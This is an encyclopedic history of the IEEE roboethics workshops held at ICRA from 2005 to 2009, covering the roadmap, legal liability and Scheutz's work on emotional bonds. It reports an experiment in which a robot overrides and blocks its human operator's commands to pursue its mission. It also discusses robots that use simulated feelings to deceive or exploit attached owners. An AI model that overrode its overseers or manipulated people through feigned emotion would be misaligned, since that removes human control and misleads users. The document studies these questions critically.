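# The IEEE roboethics workshops at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation, 2005 to 2009

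## From the Sanremo symposium to the first workshop, Barcelona 2005

A small committee of robotics researchers ran three workshops on roboethics, the applied ethics of designing, making and using robots. The committee belonged to the Robotics and Automation Society (RAS) of the IEEE, the international professional body of electrical and electronics engineers. It held each workshop alongside the annual IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA), one of the most important meetings in robotics. The workshops took place in Barcelona in April 2005, Rome in 2007 and Kobe in 2009.

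Researchers go to ICRA mainly to present reviewed technical papers. The 2007 conference drew more than 1,300 participants (La Stampa, 2007). It ran for three central days, and two more days at a separate site covered the state of the art and emerging themes (Adnkronos, *Roma invasa dai robot, al via Icra2007*, 2007). An ICRA workshop is a half-day or full-day meeting on one subject, held outside the main programme. A workshop could make roboethics accessible to a large part of the profession, but attendance was optional.

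A technical committee is a group within the society that covers one topic. The committee on roboethics, now called the Technical Committee on Robot Ethics, is meant to give the society a framework for raising ethical questions about robotics. IEEE-RAS describes its work as organising workshops, special sessions and other meetings, none of which gives it authority over what members build.

Machine ethics, a field closely related to roboethics, is the attempt to build moral rules or moral reasoning into machines. Capurro (2011), in *The Quest for Roboethics*, distinguishes thinking ethically about robots from trying to make robots think ethically, and notes that people sometimes blur the two. The work of the American roboticist Ron Arkin involves both. His *On the Ethical Quandaries of a Practicing Roboticist* describes his research for the US Army on an "artificial conscience" that would hold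 armed robots to the laws of war. Designing that software is machine ethics, but whether Arkin should do the work, and take the Army's money for it, is a question of roboethics.

Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian roboticist and the founder of Scuola di Robotica, an educational association in Genoa, coined the word "roboethics". IRI's *Roboethics*, a chronology by a robotics institute in Barcelona, dates the coinage to 2002. Veruggio (2010), in *Roboethics*, puts the first official use in 2004, which is compatible with the earlier date. In *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, Veruggio and Operto define the subject as the human ethics of those who design, manufacture and use robots, and reject any "ethical chip".

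### The Sanremo symposium, January 2004

Veruggio's association organized the First International Symposium on Roboethics, held on 30 and 31 January 2004 at Villa Nobel in Sanremo, Italy. Its partners were the Arts Lab at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, directed by Paolo Dario, and a theological institute in Rome led by José Maria Galvan of the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross. Dario and Galvan had worked together before. *The Birth of Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2005) recounts that Galvan spoke on the ethics of technology, which he called "technoethics", at a 2001 workshop on humanoid robots at Waseda University in Tokyo. Dario held that designing robots to cooperate with the general public is a very different job from building factory machines for specialists.

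The organisers wanted outsiders to attend, and they wanted publicity. *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), Scuola di Robotica's final report on the meeting, says they announced it in the Italian Senate nine days beforehand, opened it with a telegram from the President of the Republic and attracted crews from three national television news programmes. Hirochika Inoue, one of the fathers of Japan's humanoid robots, led the Japanese delegation, and Arkin was among the Americans. In a 2007 interview with Ubois, Arkin also remembered people from the Vatican, the Geneva Convention and Pugwash, the scientists' movement that grew out of concern about nuclear weapons.

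Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist, found three attitudes to ethics in the two days of debate. Some participants had no interest in ethics, saw their work as strictly technical and recognised no social or moral responsibility. Others cared about short-term questions and judged good and bad by the standards of their culture. They thought, for example, that a robot should follow social conventions, respect people and help the elderly. The rest thought about the long term, especially the digital divide (the gap in access to technology between rich and poor countries or between young and old). They wondered whether industrialised countries should develop robotics differently to make it more useful to the South.

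Cerqui's scheme is not quite neutral. Cerqui warns that the second group's values are relative, because they are those of today's industrialised countries, and credits the third group with implicitly asking what robots are for. Cerqui gives no numbers, so it is unclear how many people held each view. Still, it is striking that anyone who had travelled to a symposium on ethics held the first attitude. In *Roboethics*, Veruggio and Operto (2006) omit the warning about relative values and present the three attitudes as those of the robotics community, but two days of debate in one villa are too little evidence for that generalisation.

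Atsuo Takanishi, who builds walking and flute-playing humanoids at Waseda, instead remembered a direct clash between Europeans, Americans and Japanese (*Humanoid Robots, and the Culture and History of the Japanese People*, Takanishi, 2011). On the European side, an expert who had studied the digital divide at the United Nations argued that robots would widen the gaps between people, criticised introducing robots into homes without enough thought, and opposed using robot technology in weapons.

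The Americans replied with the example of the automatic missile defences on naval cruisers. Once somebody presses a button to start the system, it launches a missile at any incoming missile it detects, with no further human involvement. The Americans argued that a system that reacts by itself when certain preset conditions are met is already a robot, so a ban on robotics in weapons was not realistic, and they could not sign the sort of declaration that the Europeans wanted. The Japanese thought it was too soon to talk about harms or morals, because robot technology was in its earliest days and there would never be a proper robot market without useful applications.

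This account comes from one participant, Takanishi, who published it seven years later in an article about what makes Japan different. Scuola di Robotica reports a lively closing round table but mentions no declaration. Arkin partly supports Takanishi's account. He told Ubois that some colleagues, especially Europeans, got worked up about military robots, though he spoke of "no anger". But the three sides seem to have been less uniform than Takanishi suggests. Arkin, whose research had long had US military funding, said the invitation to Sanremo was one of the things that drew him into ethics. Kazuo Tanie, the Japanese president of the RAS, proposed at the end of the round table that the society create a committee on the subject.

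The World Robot Declaration, issued on 25 February 2004 by participants in a robot fair in Fukuoka, better supports Takanishi's account of the Japanese view. The participants predict that the next generation of robots will coexist with people as partners, assist them physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society. They also call for measures to make the public accept robots. Veruggio counts the declaration among the important steps towards roboethics, but this is generous because its main points are forecasts and it obliges nobody to do anything.

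### A committee inside the IEEE

The president of the RAS supported the proposal, and it moved quickly. The society established the Technical Committee on Roboethics in 2004. Its first members were Tanie, Dario and Arkin, one from each of the three sides in Takanishi's story. At the same round table, Henrik Christensen, the coordinator of the European robotics research network EURON, had proposed a workshop.

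The committee's founding declaration, which IRI reproduces, lists three concerns: "unintended warfare uses" of research results, preserving human integrity when people interact with robotic or even bionic systems, and developing the concept of robot ethics. The committee would address them through events and publications. Veruggio adds that the committee was to promote discussion among researchers, philosophers and ethicists, and to support shared tools for managing ethical issues.

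The word "unintended" covers the academic whose navigation software ends up in a missile, but not the laboratory that sets out to build military robots with defence money, as Arkin's did. In practice the committee did not keep to that limit. IEEE-RAS recalls that military robots, and whether they should ever decide to use lethal force, were a main focus of the early discussion. Arkin spoke on warfare at the first workshop.

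### Barcelona, 18 April 2005

The committee organised that workshop at ICRA 2005. IRI gives the programme: seven talks in three parts, with panel discussions afterwards.

| Part | Speaker | Talk |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to roboethics | Gianmarco Veruggio | The Birth of Roboethics |
| | R. Cordeschi and G. Tamburrini | Roboethics and Scientific Method |
| Case studies | Ron Arkin | Robotics and warfare |
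| | Paolo Dario | Ethical issues involved in hybrid bionic systems research |
| | T. Shibata | Artificial emotional creatures |
| Philosophical and theological issues | Atsuo Takanishi | Cultural Differences in the Perception of Robots in Japan and in Europe |
| | José Maria Galvan | Techno-ethical and anthropological aspects of the Synergy of Natural and Artificial Hardware |

All three case studies came from people who built the machines they discussed. Arkin worked on military robots, Dario on bionic limbs, and Shibata had designed Paro, a robot for a kind of pet therapy. This kept the discussion close to real devices, but it also meant that each speaker was examining work his own career depended on. Any outside challenge had to come from the panels, whose discussions the programme does not record.

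Takanishi returned in 2011 to the subject he had addressed in Barcelona. In the later article, he recounts that his teacher, Ichiro Kato, began work on humanoids in 1970, and that another engineering professor told Kato to stop because a two-legged metal robot would never walk. That objection was technical, whereas European and American critics, Takanishi argues, object to what humanoids would do to society or on grounds of religious taboo. One professor's remark is weak evidence of a national attitude, but Veruggio and Operto make a similar claim, that European literature is full of rebellious automata and Japanese mythology has none.

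Veruggio's contribution survives as a four-page extended abstract. Part of it seems to respond to the complaint that it was too early to raise ethics.

### Does the comparison with nuclear physics hold?

Veruggio begins by recalling that nuclear physics and genetic engineering had to face the ethical consequences of their applications under the pressure of "dramatic and troubling events", and that in many countries a shocked public demanded a halt or serious controls. He says robotics is fast becoming a science of the same rank, and predicts that in this century humanity will live alongside robots, the first alien intelligence it has ever met. He implies that roboticists should start working on the ethics now, before a disaster occurs in their own field.

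Genetic engineering, one of Veruggio's two precedents, hardly fits his description of it. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. They acted on a hazard they could imagine, before any accident forced them to. This is a better argument for early action than the one Veruggio makes, because the researchers did act early. Nuclear physics, his other precedent, is less encouraging. Some physicists raised the moral question in time but achieved little, because they had no say in the decision. In June 1945 a group under James Franck urged the American government not to attack Japan with the bomb without warning, and the government dropped it two months later.

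The harms also differ. A nuclear explosion is impossible to overlook, but most of what Veruggio fears from robots (lost jobs, dependence on machines, prices that shut people out) would build up gradually, perhaps without any single event to shock the public. That is a reason to start early, since damage could accumulate while the field waited for a disaster like Hiroshima. But it also gives the Japanese objection some force, because roboticists in 2005 had only a list of headings, while the biologists at Asilomar knew which experiments worried them.

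A year later, Veruggio revised the passage in *Roboethics Roadmap* (2006), replacing genetic engineering with bioengineering and adding computer science as a third precedent. He also acknowledged that public concern can force a field to address its ethics even without a dramatic event. The new version is more accurate, but it loses the simple lesson of the first, that ethics comes only after disaster.

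So the comparison supports something modest, and in Barcelona Veruggio asked for little more: debate across disciplines, a common language, a survey of the issues, and the roadmap he announced there. Weak evidence is enough to justify discussion, but restricting a line of research would take a better argument than two analogies. Veruggio and Operto soon went further and recommended the precautionary principle, which calls for protective measures against a threat of harm even before science has fully established cause and effect. The nuclear comparison is too weak to justify that principle. It also mixes two motives, preventing harm and sparing robotics a public backlash. A field can deal with a backlash by changing what it builds or by improving its publicity, and the history does not show which to choose.

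Veruggio had a more practical precedent in European research funding. He asks whether ethics is a matter for the individual scientist's conscience or for institutions, and the European Commission had already chosen institutions. Under its Sixth Framework Programme, every research proposal had to include a section on the ethical issues in its methods, objectives and possible implications, and proposals on sensitive matters went through an ethical review. The standards, which included human dignity, privacy and protection of the environment, came from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

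This review is a literal case of action before harm, because it takes place before the research is funded. But the Commission could question only applicants for its funds, which left out companies that paid for their own research and most of the American and Japanese laboratories on the other sides of the Sanremo dispute. The stated purpose was to make sure that the European Union did not support unethical research, which others could still support.

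### Six fields of application

Veruggio closes with the six fields in which he expects the most important problems.

- **Economy.** Machines have already replaced people in many jobs, and more intelligent machines will replace more.
- **Effects on society.** People will depend on robot servants, and addiction to robots could do more damage than addiction to television, the internet or video games.
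- **Health care.** Robotic surgery may shift attention from the patient to the technology, and robotic prostheses will run into the problems of bioethics.
- **Lack of access.** Excessive patenting could weaken competition and make robots too expensive for many of those who would benefit.
- **Deliberate abuse and terrorism.** War becomes far less costly for a side that no longer has to worry about human life.
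- **Law.** Someone has to answer for what a robot does or fails to do.

The list gives each field a few sentences, without figures or ranking. Disputes over jobs and patents are old and concern machinery in general. Arkin later complained that the Sanremo symposium and the 2007 Rome workshop had treated the issues in a general, informative way and had not applied any theory of ethics, such as utilitarian or Kantian ethics. This list is also general and applies no ethical theory.

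Veruggio's Italian version, *La nascita della Roboetica*, is a little fuller. He imagines robot armies used against less advanced peoples, with enormous loss of life on one side. Under law, he lists the designer, the user and the robot as candidates for blame. Including the robot fits poorly with his own definition, because if roboethics concerns only the conduct of people, a robot cannot be among those responsible.

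### Connecting a prosthesis to the nervous system

Dario's talk, on hybrid bionic systems, belonged to the health-care field. Such systems join a living nervous system to an artificial device so that signals can pass between them. The programme gives only the talk's title, but his laboratory in Pisa was then leading two European projects on these systems, CYBERHAND and NEUROBOTICS, and the ethical problems are easiest to see in those projects.

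CYBERHAND aimed to develop an artificial hand for amputees. Electrodes in the arm's nerves would pick up the commands the brain still sends to the missing hand. They would also carry signals from sensors in the artificial fingers back into the nerves, so the wearer could feel what the hand was holding. NEUROBOTICS was a broader programme that combined neuroscience and robotics to study human-machine hybrids beyond replacement limbs, including ways to extend what a healthy person can do.

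An amputee can already wear a prosthetic hand that needs no surgery on the nerves. A neural implant therefore has to be enough of an improvement to justify an operation, and any long-term harm the electrodes do to the nerve, in someone whose life is not in danger. The first volunteers take that risk largely for the benefit of later patients, and they have to consent before anyone can tell them how large it is. Veruggio and Operto, drawing on work by Wagner, Cannon and Van der Loos, ask under what conditions it is acceptable to use neuro-robotics in general, at what point in its development its use may expand, and how to weigh the risks against the benefits.

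They also ask where compensation ends and enhancement begins, a question that matters more for NEUROBOTICS. A new hand restores something that most people have, but the same electrodes and software might one day drive a hand stronger than a natural one, or a third arm. Enhancement can't be prevented simply by banning the device, because that would ban the therapy too, and a laboratory that perfects the therapy also develops much of what enhancement requires. Veruggio and Operto leave open whether some technologies should be off limits even if they can heal.

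The committee's aim of preserving human integrity does not settle the matter either, because the implant violates integrity if that means a body free of machinery but restores it if that means a body with its functions intact. In November 2005, seven months after the workshop, a European project named ETHICBOTS held its first meeting in Naples. One of its three subjects was the physical, invasive joining of people and machines.

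## Rome 2007: the roadmap, legal responsibility and robots that disobey

The second workshop ran all day on Saturday, 14 April 2007, at the School of Engineering of La Sapienza university in Rome. The official conference programme (IEEE, 2007) lists Veruggio, Arkin and Takanishi as organisers but no speakers. Slides, papers and later bibliographies attribute at least five contributions to the workshop. *The Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio and Operto, 2007) surveyed the ethical problems in each branch of robotics. Peter Asaro, a philosopher then at Umeå University in Sweden, contributed "Robots and Responsibility from a Legal Perspective". *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy*, by Matthias Scheutz and Charles Crowell, reported two experiments from the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. Takanishi's paper concerned the acceptance of robots in Japan, and H. B. Shim's a charter of robot ethics that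 the South Korean government was drafting.

### Making the roadmap

Veruggio had announced the roadmap in Barcelona. EURON agreed in 2005 to fund it, and Scuola di Robotica coordinated the work around a meeting in Genoa in February and March 2006. Veruggio explains in *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap* that the organisers looked for people who had taken part in earlier activities on the subject, had a "cross-cultural attitude" and were interested in applied ethics. They asked each participant for a main contribution on their own speciality and a few more on other topics. More than 50 people from the sciences and humanities contributed.

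These criteria suited a working meeting, but they excluded the roboticists Cerqui had met in Sanremo, who saw their work as strictly technical. A document for the whole profession needed their objections too. The organisers later shared the document more widely. Participants received the first release in May 2006, selected scholars a revision in September, and internet forums another in January 2007. Veruggio and Operto brought release 1.3 to Rome.

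It sorts robots into eight classes, mostly following EURON's own technical roadmap:

- humanoids
- industrial robots
- robot servants and intelligent homes
- network robots
- outdoor robots, for land, sea, air and space
- robots for health care and quality of life
- military robots
- robots for education and entertainment

In Barcelona, Veruggio had listed problem areas, such as law and the economy, in which nobody in a robotics laboratory specialises. Under the new scheme, someone who builds surgical robots can go straight to the part about surgical robots. The scheme is repetitive, however, because safety and privacy come up in almost every part. Problems that come from all robots together, such as their total effect on employment, have no natural place in it.

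The roadmap covers only the following ten years, so it leaves out consciousness, free will and emotions in robots, along with the question of whether robots deserve rights. It also leaves out machine ethics. Veruggio and Operto add that it is not a declaration of principles, because the Genoa group had no authority to issue one.

Their slides nevertheless contain thirteen "principles to be followed in roboethics", from human dignity to responsibility towards the biosphere. Most closely match article headings in UNESCO's Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights of October 2005. Borrowing from medicine made sense for a field with no principles of its own. But the list leaves out UNESCO's articles on people who lack the capacity to consent and on respect for human vulnerability, the two that would matter most for a robot that looks after somebody with dementia.

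### The entry on humanoids

In Rome, Veruggio and Operto used humanoids as their worked example, starting with the benefits. Humanoids could do very difficult tasks, act as companions and adapt quickly to new situations. Japan, with its ageing population, hopes they will help old people stay active without burdening others. Research on humanoids should also produce platforms for studying the human body.

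Some of the problems are technical. A humanoid may evaluate situations unreliably and behave unpredictably, and investigators may be unable to trace why it acted. A wrong action could endanger people, and someone with bad intentions could take control of the machine. Other problems are social and psychological, including unemployment, attachment to robots, confusion between the real and the artificial, and feeling subordinate to machines. Veruggio and Operto also warn that humanoids could become a tool for controlling people long before any robot is conscious.

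They recommend that standards committees set up working groups to study international rules for commercial robots. They also say that operators should be able to limit a robot's autonomy when nobody can guarantee that it will behave correctly, and that each robot should have hardware and software keys to prevent illegal use, a black-box recorder like an aircraft's, a serial number, and encryption for sensitive data.

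An engineer could build all of this, which was not true of the Barcelona list. But these measures cover only the technical problems. For the others, including unemployment and attachment, the entry recommends only that engineers receive "cross-cultural updates" to help them monitor the long-term effects of robotics.

The Korean charter was more ambitious. According to a National Geographic report that Capurro reproduces, it would cover standards for users and manufacturers and also ethical standards to program into the robots, so it combined roboethics with machine ethics. The government wanted to prevent people and robots from abusing each other. Mark Tilden, a designer of toy robots, thought it might be premature to start from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and compared giving robots morals to teaching an ant to yodel. His objection to programmed ethics is fair, but rules for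 manufacturers don't require robots to have any moral ability.

### Does animism explain Japanese acceptance of robots?

In Rome, Veruggio and Operto repeated their claim that Japanese mythology has no rebellious automata, and said the roadmap should analyse such differences. Takanishi, who later described the regional split at Sanremo, addressed the Japanese side in a paper on *mottainai*, an expression of regret at waste. Naho Kitano, a researcher at Takanishi's university, Waseda, had published another explanation in a journal four months before the workshop. Kitano attributes the Japanese welcome for robots to animism, the belief that things have spirits, and to *rinri* (ethics).

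Wright (2021), in *Animism, Rinri, Modernization; the Base of Japanese Robotics*, summarises a related paper by Kitano. Japanese tradition attributed spirits to the sun and the mountains, and later to artefacts. Owners used to write their name on a tool with the date of its first use, when it acquired its spirit through contact with them. People still take broken tools to a temple to be burned. In 2005 the company Tmsuk took its robot Kiyomori to a shrine to pray for its success. On this view, a tool is not a person in its own right, because its spirit depends on its owner. *Rinri*, the study of harmony in relationships, puts social harmony above the individual, so a robot can enter society as part of existing relationships.

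The customs are suggestive but don't establish a cause. A company might visit a shrine before any risky venture, whatever its customers think of the product. Cross-cultural surveys also cast doubt on the premise that the Japanese are uniquely accepting of robots. And the Japanese government, industry and universities have worked to present robots as part of the national culture, so the link with tradition may partly result from that effort.

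Makoto Kureha (呉羽, 2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), criticises the wider theory of "techno-animism", the idea that the Japanese recognise a soul in artefacts and seek a friendly relationship with them. Kureha disputes that the Japanese have these attitudes, that the attitudes come from tradition, and that they would be a good basis for living with machines.

The theory also conflates believing that a thing has a spirit with being on good terms with it. A medieval Japanese picture scroll tells of discarded household tools that come to life and take revenge on the people who threw them away. These tools are not automata, but they are artefacts that rebel, and animism makes their rebellion possible. The story is hard to reconcile with the views of Veruggio and Operto, as well as with Kitano's.

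### Who answers for the harm?

A black box can establish what a robot did, but somebody must still decide whether the designer, maker, owner, user or nobody is responsible for the harm. In his Rome paper, Asaro proposes to begin this task, called responsibility ascription, with the law. His main reason, quoted by the Italian legal scholar Pagallo, is that no moral theory is generally accepted, but the law already provides "a system for understanding agency and responsibility". Roboticists can therefore start on the ethical problems before philosophers agree on the right moral theory or on what moral agency is.

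In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (2006), Asaro had already given robot ethics a practical aim, to prevent robots from doing harm and people from unjustly avoiding responsibility. Asaro treats robots as "socio-technical systems", which include people as well as machinery, and looks to legal theory for ways to distribute responsibility within them.

Existing law already covers many harms that robots could cause. Suppose a kitchen robot spills boiling water on a guest. Product liability can make the manufacturer pay if the gripper was faulty, the design unsafe or the warnings inadequate. If the owner ignored the instructions, the guest can sue the owner for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. In either case, the court does not have to decide whether the robot is an agent. Asaro was still making this point some years later, and is quoted in Stanford CIS's *Legal Issues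 with Robots* as saying that product liability mostly applies to robots "as it always has", though some cases will be difficult and courts will set new precedents.

Legal responsibility is harder to assign when a robot learns. In 2006 Tamburrini, one of the Barcelona speakers, and Dante Marino wrote a paper on how far anyone can predict or explain what such a robot does; Capurro reprints the abstract. The kitchen robot might leave the factory in good order and then learn to rush about with full pans because its owner rewards quick service. Negligence usually depends on what a reasonable person could have foreseen, and perhaps neither the maker nor the owner could have foreseen this. Product liability usually requires a defect that was there when the product left the maker, and a court might find none, which could leave the burned guest with nobody to sue.

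The law can fill this gap with strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof of fault, as keepers of dangerous animals often must. That compensates the guest, but it doesn't mean anyone deserves blame, and serious crimes generally require a guilty state of mind. In *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2016), Asaro calls liability a central ethical issue as machines become more autonomous, and closely links legal culpability to moral responsibility.

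Pagallo replies to Asaro that lawyers must rethink the traditional framework to deal with robots. He considers other writers' comparison of robots to slaves in Roman law. A slave had no rights or duties but could make decisions that affected the master's rights and liabilities, and could trade with a fund called the *peculium*. An owner might similarly give a trading robot a limited fund and risk no more than that. Pagallo thinks the comparison oversimplifies Roman law and relies too much on seeing robots in human terms, but he keeps the idea that a person can be responsible for a robot's behaviour much as an employer is for an employee's.

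The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Pagallo (2011) grants that lawyers largely agree about liability for robots already in use. *Whose Robot Is It Anyway*, a 2020 law-review article, argues that strict liability, negligence and compulsory no-fault insurance all fail to deal adequately with robots based on artificial intelligence. But it proposes supplementing existing liability with rules such as predetermined levels of care, which Asaro could accept.

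Asaro's advice to start with the law is therefore sound for injuries. It is also a partial answer to Arkin's complaint that the Rome workshop applied no ethical theory, since a court can compensate the guest without one. The law helps much less when a robot wrongs someone without injuring them, for instance by misleading them about what it feels. Scheutz and Crowell's experiments raised that problem and the question of whether a robot may disobey.

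### A robot that overrides its operator

Scheutz and Crowell argue that people will treat robots differently from computers or cars, because robots have bodies and make some of their own decisions. Their first experiment tested how people respond when a robot puts the mission ahead of their orders.

On an imaginary planet, a person and a robot had three minutes to investigate rocks and send the data to an orbiting spacecraft. Only the robot had a transmitter, and interference kept changing where it could transmit from. The robot could measure the field only where it stood, so it had to move around to find a good spot. The team failed if it sent nothing in time.

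The person was in charge, but the robot ranked several goals, among them obeying commands and finding a place to transmit. In the control condition, obedience always came first. In the autonomy condition, if the team had found no transmission point after two minutes, the search could take priority over obedience, and the person could not interrupt it.

Five subjects did five tasks in each condition and then answered eleven questions, such as how well the robot had followed commands and how good a team member it was. Scheutz and Crowell used an analysis of variance, which tests whether average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, and found no significant effect of autonomy or of the question asked. A separate analysis showed that subjects differed in their average ratings (F(4, 90) = 2.949, p = .024) and in which condition they preferred (F(3, 90) = 2.774, p = .046). Scheutz and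 Crowell conclude that there may be no simple answer to whether people accept a robot's autonomous decisions.

The evidence for even this cautious conclusion is thin. With five people, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the conditions. One subject's ratings for one condition also appear to be missing. Five people in two conditions should give the interaction four degrees of freedom, but the paper reports three, and the total fits nine sets of eleven answers instead of ten. That would leave only four people who could show a preference. The analysis also treats each person's eleven answers as independent, although someone who likes the robot will tend to rate it highly throughout. This makes p = .046, already close to the usual limit of .05, hard to rely on.

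The robot's design conflicts with the roadmap's recommendation that operators be able to limit autonomy, because the robot ignores its operator and cannot be stopped. But it disobeys the latest order for the sake of the mission, which the operator presumably also wants to complete. Anti-lock brakes similarly override the driver by releasing a wheel that would otherwise lock, and few drivers object. The case is also easy to analyze in Asaro's legal terms, because programmers wrote the two-minute rule. If the robot had knocked somebody over on its way to a transmission point, a court would know to examine their decision.

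Scheutz and Crowell are less sure that disobedience is acceptable, even for a larger goal. They point out that the robot's way of weighing its goals rests on a version of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall results. They wonder whether researchers should study such robots before philosophers have clarified what the theory implies.

### A robot that sounds afraid

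The second experiment had 35 subjects and a simpler task. The robot already held the data, and the subject had three minutes to guide it by spoken instructions to a place where it could transmit. After one minute the robot warned that its battery was low and that they had to hurry, and it gave a similar warning a minute later. For some subjects its voice sounded stressed from the first warning and more stressed after the second, while for the others it stayed the same. Scheutz and Crowell also varied whether the subject was near the robot or far away.

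Before and after the task, subjects answered five questions about robots in general. One was whether robots should "have their own goals and be somewhat autonomous rather than fully controlled by people". Answers changed differently in the two voice conditions (F(1, 310) = 4.05, p < .05). Agreement with the autonomy question rose significantly among subjects who heard the stressed voice (t(56) = 2.66, p = .01). Scheutz and Crowell infer that the right emotional expression can help people see a robot as a partly autonomous agent.

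This analysis has the same statistical problem. Its 56 degrees of freedom are too many for a test that counts each of 35 people once, so it must treat several answers from one person as separate evidence. The risk of a chance finding is also high, because an analysis with four factors tests fifteen effects. If none were real, about half of such analyses would still produce at least one p-value below .05. The p-value for the autonomy finding is well below .05, but a standard correction would raise it to about .05 if Scheutz and Crowell checked all five questions in the same way. The stressed voice may well have changed people's opinions, but establishing that would take a larger study.

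The robot also did not disobey anyone. The experiment measured opinions about autonomy in general, so it does not show whether a frightened voice would make people tolerate a robot that overrode their own orders.

Scheutz and Crowell were troubled that the voice was meant to make people work harder by giving the impression that the robot was stressed and afraid. The robot was "stressed" only in the sense that its goals had become urgent; it felt nothing and was not aware of being stressed. Scheutz and Crowell conclude that such displays are to some extent deceptive, and ask whether robots should use them to achieve their goals.

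A smoke alarm also conveys urgency, and nobody thinks it is frightened. The voice is deceptive only if it works by making people believe the robot has feelings. Researchers could check this by explaining the voice to half the subjects beforehand. If the informed subjects responded as strongly as the others, the effect would not depend on a false belief, although they might still find it manipulative.

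Arkin had a similar worry about his own work on Sony's robot dog AIBO and its humanoid QRIO. In Georgia Tech's *From the Battlefield to the Bedroom*, he writes that such robots use psychological models to "tap deeply into an emotional vein unbeknownst to the observer". He compares this to advertising and cinema, but adds that a robot's physical body gives it a special dimension. Arkin's entertainment robots were also supposed to be partners for life, unlike a film, which ends after two hours.

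Scheutz and Crowell worried about how others might use research like theirs. If people turned out to be more truthful with robots than with humans, robots might soon be interrogating suspects. If people found robots more believable, companies would use them to sell things. Scheutz and Crowell had previously taken a university review board's approval as a sign that an experiment was ethically sound. But such boards mainly protect participants, who face little risk from three minutes with a worried-sounding robot. The larger risk is to future customers and suspects, whom the boards are not meant to protect.

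## Kobe 2009: emotional attachment, care robots and weapons

Scheutz helped to organise the third workshop, in Kobe, Japan, where he returned to the problem of robots that play on people's feelings. The other organisers were Veruggio, Arkin, Takanishi, Fiorella Operto and Jorge Solis, a colleague of Takanishi's at Waseda. A blog post of 20 December 2008, *Roboethics Workshop at IEEE Conference in Japan* (2008), passed on the call for papers, with abstracts due by 14 January.

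The organisers invited papers in six areas:

- social questions, such as robots and the job market
- psychological questions about children and the elderly
- legal questions, including liability and how to identify robots that act autonomously
- medical robots and prostheses
- responsibility and international law in warfare
- the environment

Veruggio's Barcelona list included patents and unequal access to robots, which the Kobe call does not mention. The call adds the environment, but its examples, cleaning up toxic waste and using renewable energy, are jobs for robots more than ethical problems with them, unlike the other topics.

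The blog post gave the date as 19 May, which is almost certainly a mistake, because IEEE's *ICRA 2009* (2009) dates the whole conference to 12–17 May. The committee's *Call for papers* (2011) for the next workshop confirms that the Kobe meeting took place, but the exact day is uncertain.

The programme is missing too. Scheutz's paper is the only documented contribution to the workshop, and there is no record of a Japanese talk. Japanese roboticists discussed the subject in Tokyo that November, at a separate workshop that Takanishi and Solis helped to organise. Takanishi and Shibata, who had both spoken in Barcelona, are on the programme from UTCP, a philosophy centre at the University of Tokyo. Takanishi was to speak on humanoids and Japanese culture, and Shibata on fitting therapy robots into social systems.

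### A bond that runs one way

A unidirectional emotional bond is a person's attachment to a robot that cannot return it. Scheutz (2009), in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, traces such bonds to the limited autonomy that robots already have. A machine that moves about and decides some things for itself looks like an agent, so people treat it as one, and some become attached to it. Between two people, empathy and guilt usually limit how far one exploits the other's affection. The robot has neither, so somebody else can use the bond for their own ends. In a chapter of the same title for an MIT Press anthology, Scheutz (2011) gives the example of a company that uses the owner's bond with the robot to promote products.

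There is good evidence for the early part of this argument. *Are friends electric?* (Prescott and Robillard, 2020) describes an experiment with an expressive robot called Zeno. Children were more likely to rate it "like a machine" if they saw the operator press a button on its chest than if a remote command triggered the same behaviour, so the appearance of autonomy mattered. Prescott and Robillard also report attachment among owners of cleaning robots, which nobody designed to be sociable. Hiroshi Kobayashi, who developed the humanoid Saya, says in a news report reproduced by Capurro that children even start crying when they are scolded. He insists that Saya has no intelligence and is "just a tool".

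It is less clear that the danger to the owner comes from the robot's lack of guilt. The people who run the company can presumably feel guilt and may go ahead anyway, as confidence tricksters do. But a trickster has to win each victim's trust, whereas the company can use trust the robot has already earned, possibly in thousands of homes at once. It could add the sales talk in a routine software update, which the owner may have agreed to in the terms of use. A hacker could do the same without anyone's agreement.

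How well this would work depends on the strength of the attachment. Rabb, Law and colleagues, including Scheutz, place attachment to robots on a spectrum from weak to strong. Someone who names a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, may be fond of it without being willing to take its advice.

### Would real feelings help?

As a remedy, Scheutz proposes giving robots affect of their own, meaning emotions, moods and similar states. A robot that could feel guilt, for example, would have a restraint on its actions. Scheutz considers the drawbacks of this remedy in *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*.

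Scheutz imagines a robot helping an elderly woman out of bed when she shows that she is in pain. The robot needs no empathy to finish the job, but if it doesn't react, she may conclude that it does not care. A robot without affect can therefore hurt people. He argues that robots with affect can also do harm, whether they feel it or only display it.

| Robot's affect | If the robot handles the interaction badly | If the robot handles it well |
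|---|---|---|
| Displayed but not felt | The person may suffer | The person may form a one-way bond, which leaves them open to exploitation |
| Genuine | The person and the robot may both suffer | The robot can suffer much as people do |

Scheutz concludes that developing affective robots is the lesser evil, and that people might even be morally obliged to do it. He expects affect to help robots make good-enough decisions quickly, when they have no time to calculate the best one.

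The remedy is a weak defence against exploitation, though, because anyone who can rewrite a robot's sales talk can probably also switch off its guilt. Genuine feelings could even make exploitation easier, because a company could truthfully tell owners that their robot would suffer if they stopped paying for it. Manufacturing large numbers of beings that can suffer is also a much more serious harm than making people feel neglected by a machine. Scheutz points out that having children also creates beings that can suffer, but parents, unlike robot manufacturers, do not normally create them in order to sell them.

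Baumgaertner and Weiss, in *Do Emotions Matter in the Ethics of Human-Robot Interaction?*, argue that good care depends on the carer's behaviour, whatever motivates it. A tired nurse may comfort a patient without feeling much sympathy. If they are right, a care robot needs to behave well but doesn't need feelings. This is a better answer to the problem of the elderly woman than Scheutz's, but it doesn't address the robot that promotes products, which may behave well until it starts selling. Preventing that requires secure software and rules for whoever controls the robot, such as a ban on advertising through care robots.

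### Companions for the old and for autistic children

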